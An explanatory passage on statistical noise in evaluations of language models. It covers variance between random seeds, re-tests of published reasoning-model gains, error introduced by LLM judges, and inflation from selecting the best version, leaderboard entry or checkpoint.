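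*What Broke & Why* calculates that when reinforcement learning scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. It warns against replacing this standard deviation with the fluctuation in scores within a single training run.

In the invented example of a 3-point lead, the interval for the difference in method depends heavily on σ. If each system was trained once and σ is 0.8 points, the interval widens slightly, from (−1.5, +7.5) to about (−2.0, +8.0). If σ is 4.4 points, it widens to (−10, +16). A reader with one published score and one new score cannot tell which value of σ is closer to the truth.

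### Reasoning models tested again

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested how many published gains in mathematical reasoning were larger than chance alone would explain. They first ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500, changing only the random seed for sampling answers.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to the 30 questions in AIME 2024 can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation for that test in the paper's later results is 8.9 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs of one model will often differ by more than a typical claimed gain. The paper recommends averaging at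 least ten runs on tests this small.

They then retested published models in one evaluation setup, with ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the others. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
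| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues could not confirm most of the reported gains from applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill. They found no significant gain for the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. They judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests.

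Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not already had reasoning training, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the gains on AIME 2024 largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and on MATH-500 these models still scored below the version Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions, which got 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was an exception, and beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six tests.

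The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up best, including on AIME 2025, but this does not show that it is a better method than reinforcement learning. The supervised models learned from worked solutions by stronger models. R1-Distill had already had such training before reinforcement learning, so it had less left to gain.

Some of the negative verdicts may also be too harsh. The paper's opening chart compares average scores with the spread between single runs of R1-Distill, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is 4.7 points, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of 2.0, so the gain is unlikely to come from luck in sampling the answers. It could still come from luck in the choice of problems, because 4.7 points is less than one and a half problems out of 30, and repeating the same test can't rule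 that out. The study also tested only one trained copy of each model, so it can't show which methods would succeed again with a new training seed.

### Benchmarks scored by another model

Many benchmarks ask questions with no single correct answer, so a language model, called the judge, rates each response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how small a difference such benchmarks can detect. Nine judges rated each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses came from 14 models, each run with three different prompts.

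A judge adds a source of error that more questions can't remove. In simplified form, when q questions and j judges rate each system once, the variance of its score is

A/q + J/j + R/(qj).

A measures how much systems do unusually well on particular questions, J measures how much particular judges favour particular systems, and R is everything else. With a single judge, adding questions shrinks A/q and R/(qj) towards zero but does not change J.

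Depending on the benchmark, two systems had to differ by 0.41 to 1.24 points before the difference was significant. Anand then collected 60 improvements that published papers had claimed on such rating scales and converted them to a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the threshold for significance was 0.54 points at its normal length of 80 questions, and all 17 claimed improvements were smaller.

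Other benchmarks ask the judge which of two responses is better. Judges agreed much more closely on this question, but 37 of 53 claimed gains in win rate were still below the threshold, which was about 10 points for the best-known benchmarks. Judges also favoured the response they saw first, and a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its response came first than when it came second. The median claimed gain was 7.0 points, so a paper that always shows its own system's response first could report a typical gain without any real improvement.

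The thresholds are less certain for the papers' own tests because most of the 60 claims come from benchmarks that Anand did not measure, and the nine judges included a deliberately weak one. The MT-Bench result is stronger, since a trial with that benchmark's own scoring instructions lowered the threshold only from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched material. A claimed gain below the threshold may still be real, but the score alone is not good evidence for it. If a paper claims only that one particular judge prefers its system, that judge's preferences are part of the claim and not an error.

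### The best of several equal versions

The calculations so far assume that the team tested one version of its model. If it tests several and reports the best score, luck inflates that score, just as it inflates the highest of many published scores for one method. The versions here are all equally good, unlike the settings in the earlier tuning example, so picking the highest scorer raises the reported score without improving the model.

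Suppose k such versions have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ points. The highest-scoring one will on average score σ × m(k) points too high, where m(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(k) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

For a version that scores about 78% on 400 questions, σ is 2.1 points if each version gets different questions. If they all get the same questions, part of the luck affects every version equally and doesn't change which one scores highest. In the invented example, the paired standard error is 1.7 points, so each version's separate error is 1.7/√2, or 1.2 points.

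| Versions tested | Inflation, different questions | Inflation, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |

The inflation is smaller when the versions differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives it as (1 − h²) × σ × m(k), where σ is now the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the measured scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points and half their variance comes from real differences, the winner's score is still about 1.5 points too high.

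A similar bias arises when a team tests changes one at a time and keeps those that seem to help. Suppose a change really lowers the score by 2 points, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain will average about 1 point.

Leaderboards select winners in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks on 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again. They estimate that selection inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A team that takes the published record as its baseline is therefore usually trying to beat a score slightly inflated by luck, which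 makes a gain harder to show.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Teams that fine-tune models often save copies, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. If the team in the invented example scored ten checkpoints on the 400 test questions and published the best score, picking the best could by itself account for about 1.9 points of its 3-point gain.

That figure is close to an upper limit, because checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right. *Winning by Peeking* measured the inflation in ORCETRA, a system that had tried dozens of candidate models on the test data and reported the best score. The inflation reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a simple formula for independent errors predicts. Even so, it changed the winner on many datasets. When the researchers chose models on separate data and gave every system equal computing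 time, ORCETRA's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Using separate data accounted for 4.8 percentage points of that drop, and equalizing computing time accounted for most of the rest.

In robotics the gap can be much larger. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) compared the best of about 20 checkpoints with the average of the last five, and the best scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the training method. Some of this difference is real, because robots can get worse late in training. One method's success rate at closing a dishwasher peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. A user would want the better checkpoint, but a team needs one set of trials to choose it and another to measure how good it is.

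Choosing the best checkpoint does not necessarily favour the new method if the baseline's checkpoint is chosen the same way. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) scored its models under several rules for choosing a checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoints, instead of stopping every model at the same point, added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new method. The new method's largest leads held under every rule, but several leads of less than a point switched to a different model when the rule changed. The paper also notes that most papers on this kind of training don't state how they chose a checkpoint, so a reader who copies one of their scores can't tell how much of it is due to luck.

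As with tuning, the remedy is to choose using development questions and run the test only once, at the end. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, did this with three changes to a small coding agent. In the first tests, the changes seemed to improve the agent by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, with the criterion for success fixed in advance, two changes made it worse, by 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third improved it by 4.10 points but narrowly failed the criterion, so it may well be a real improvement that the test was too small to confirm.
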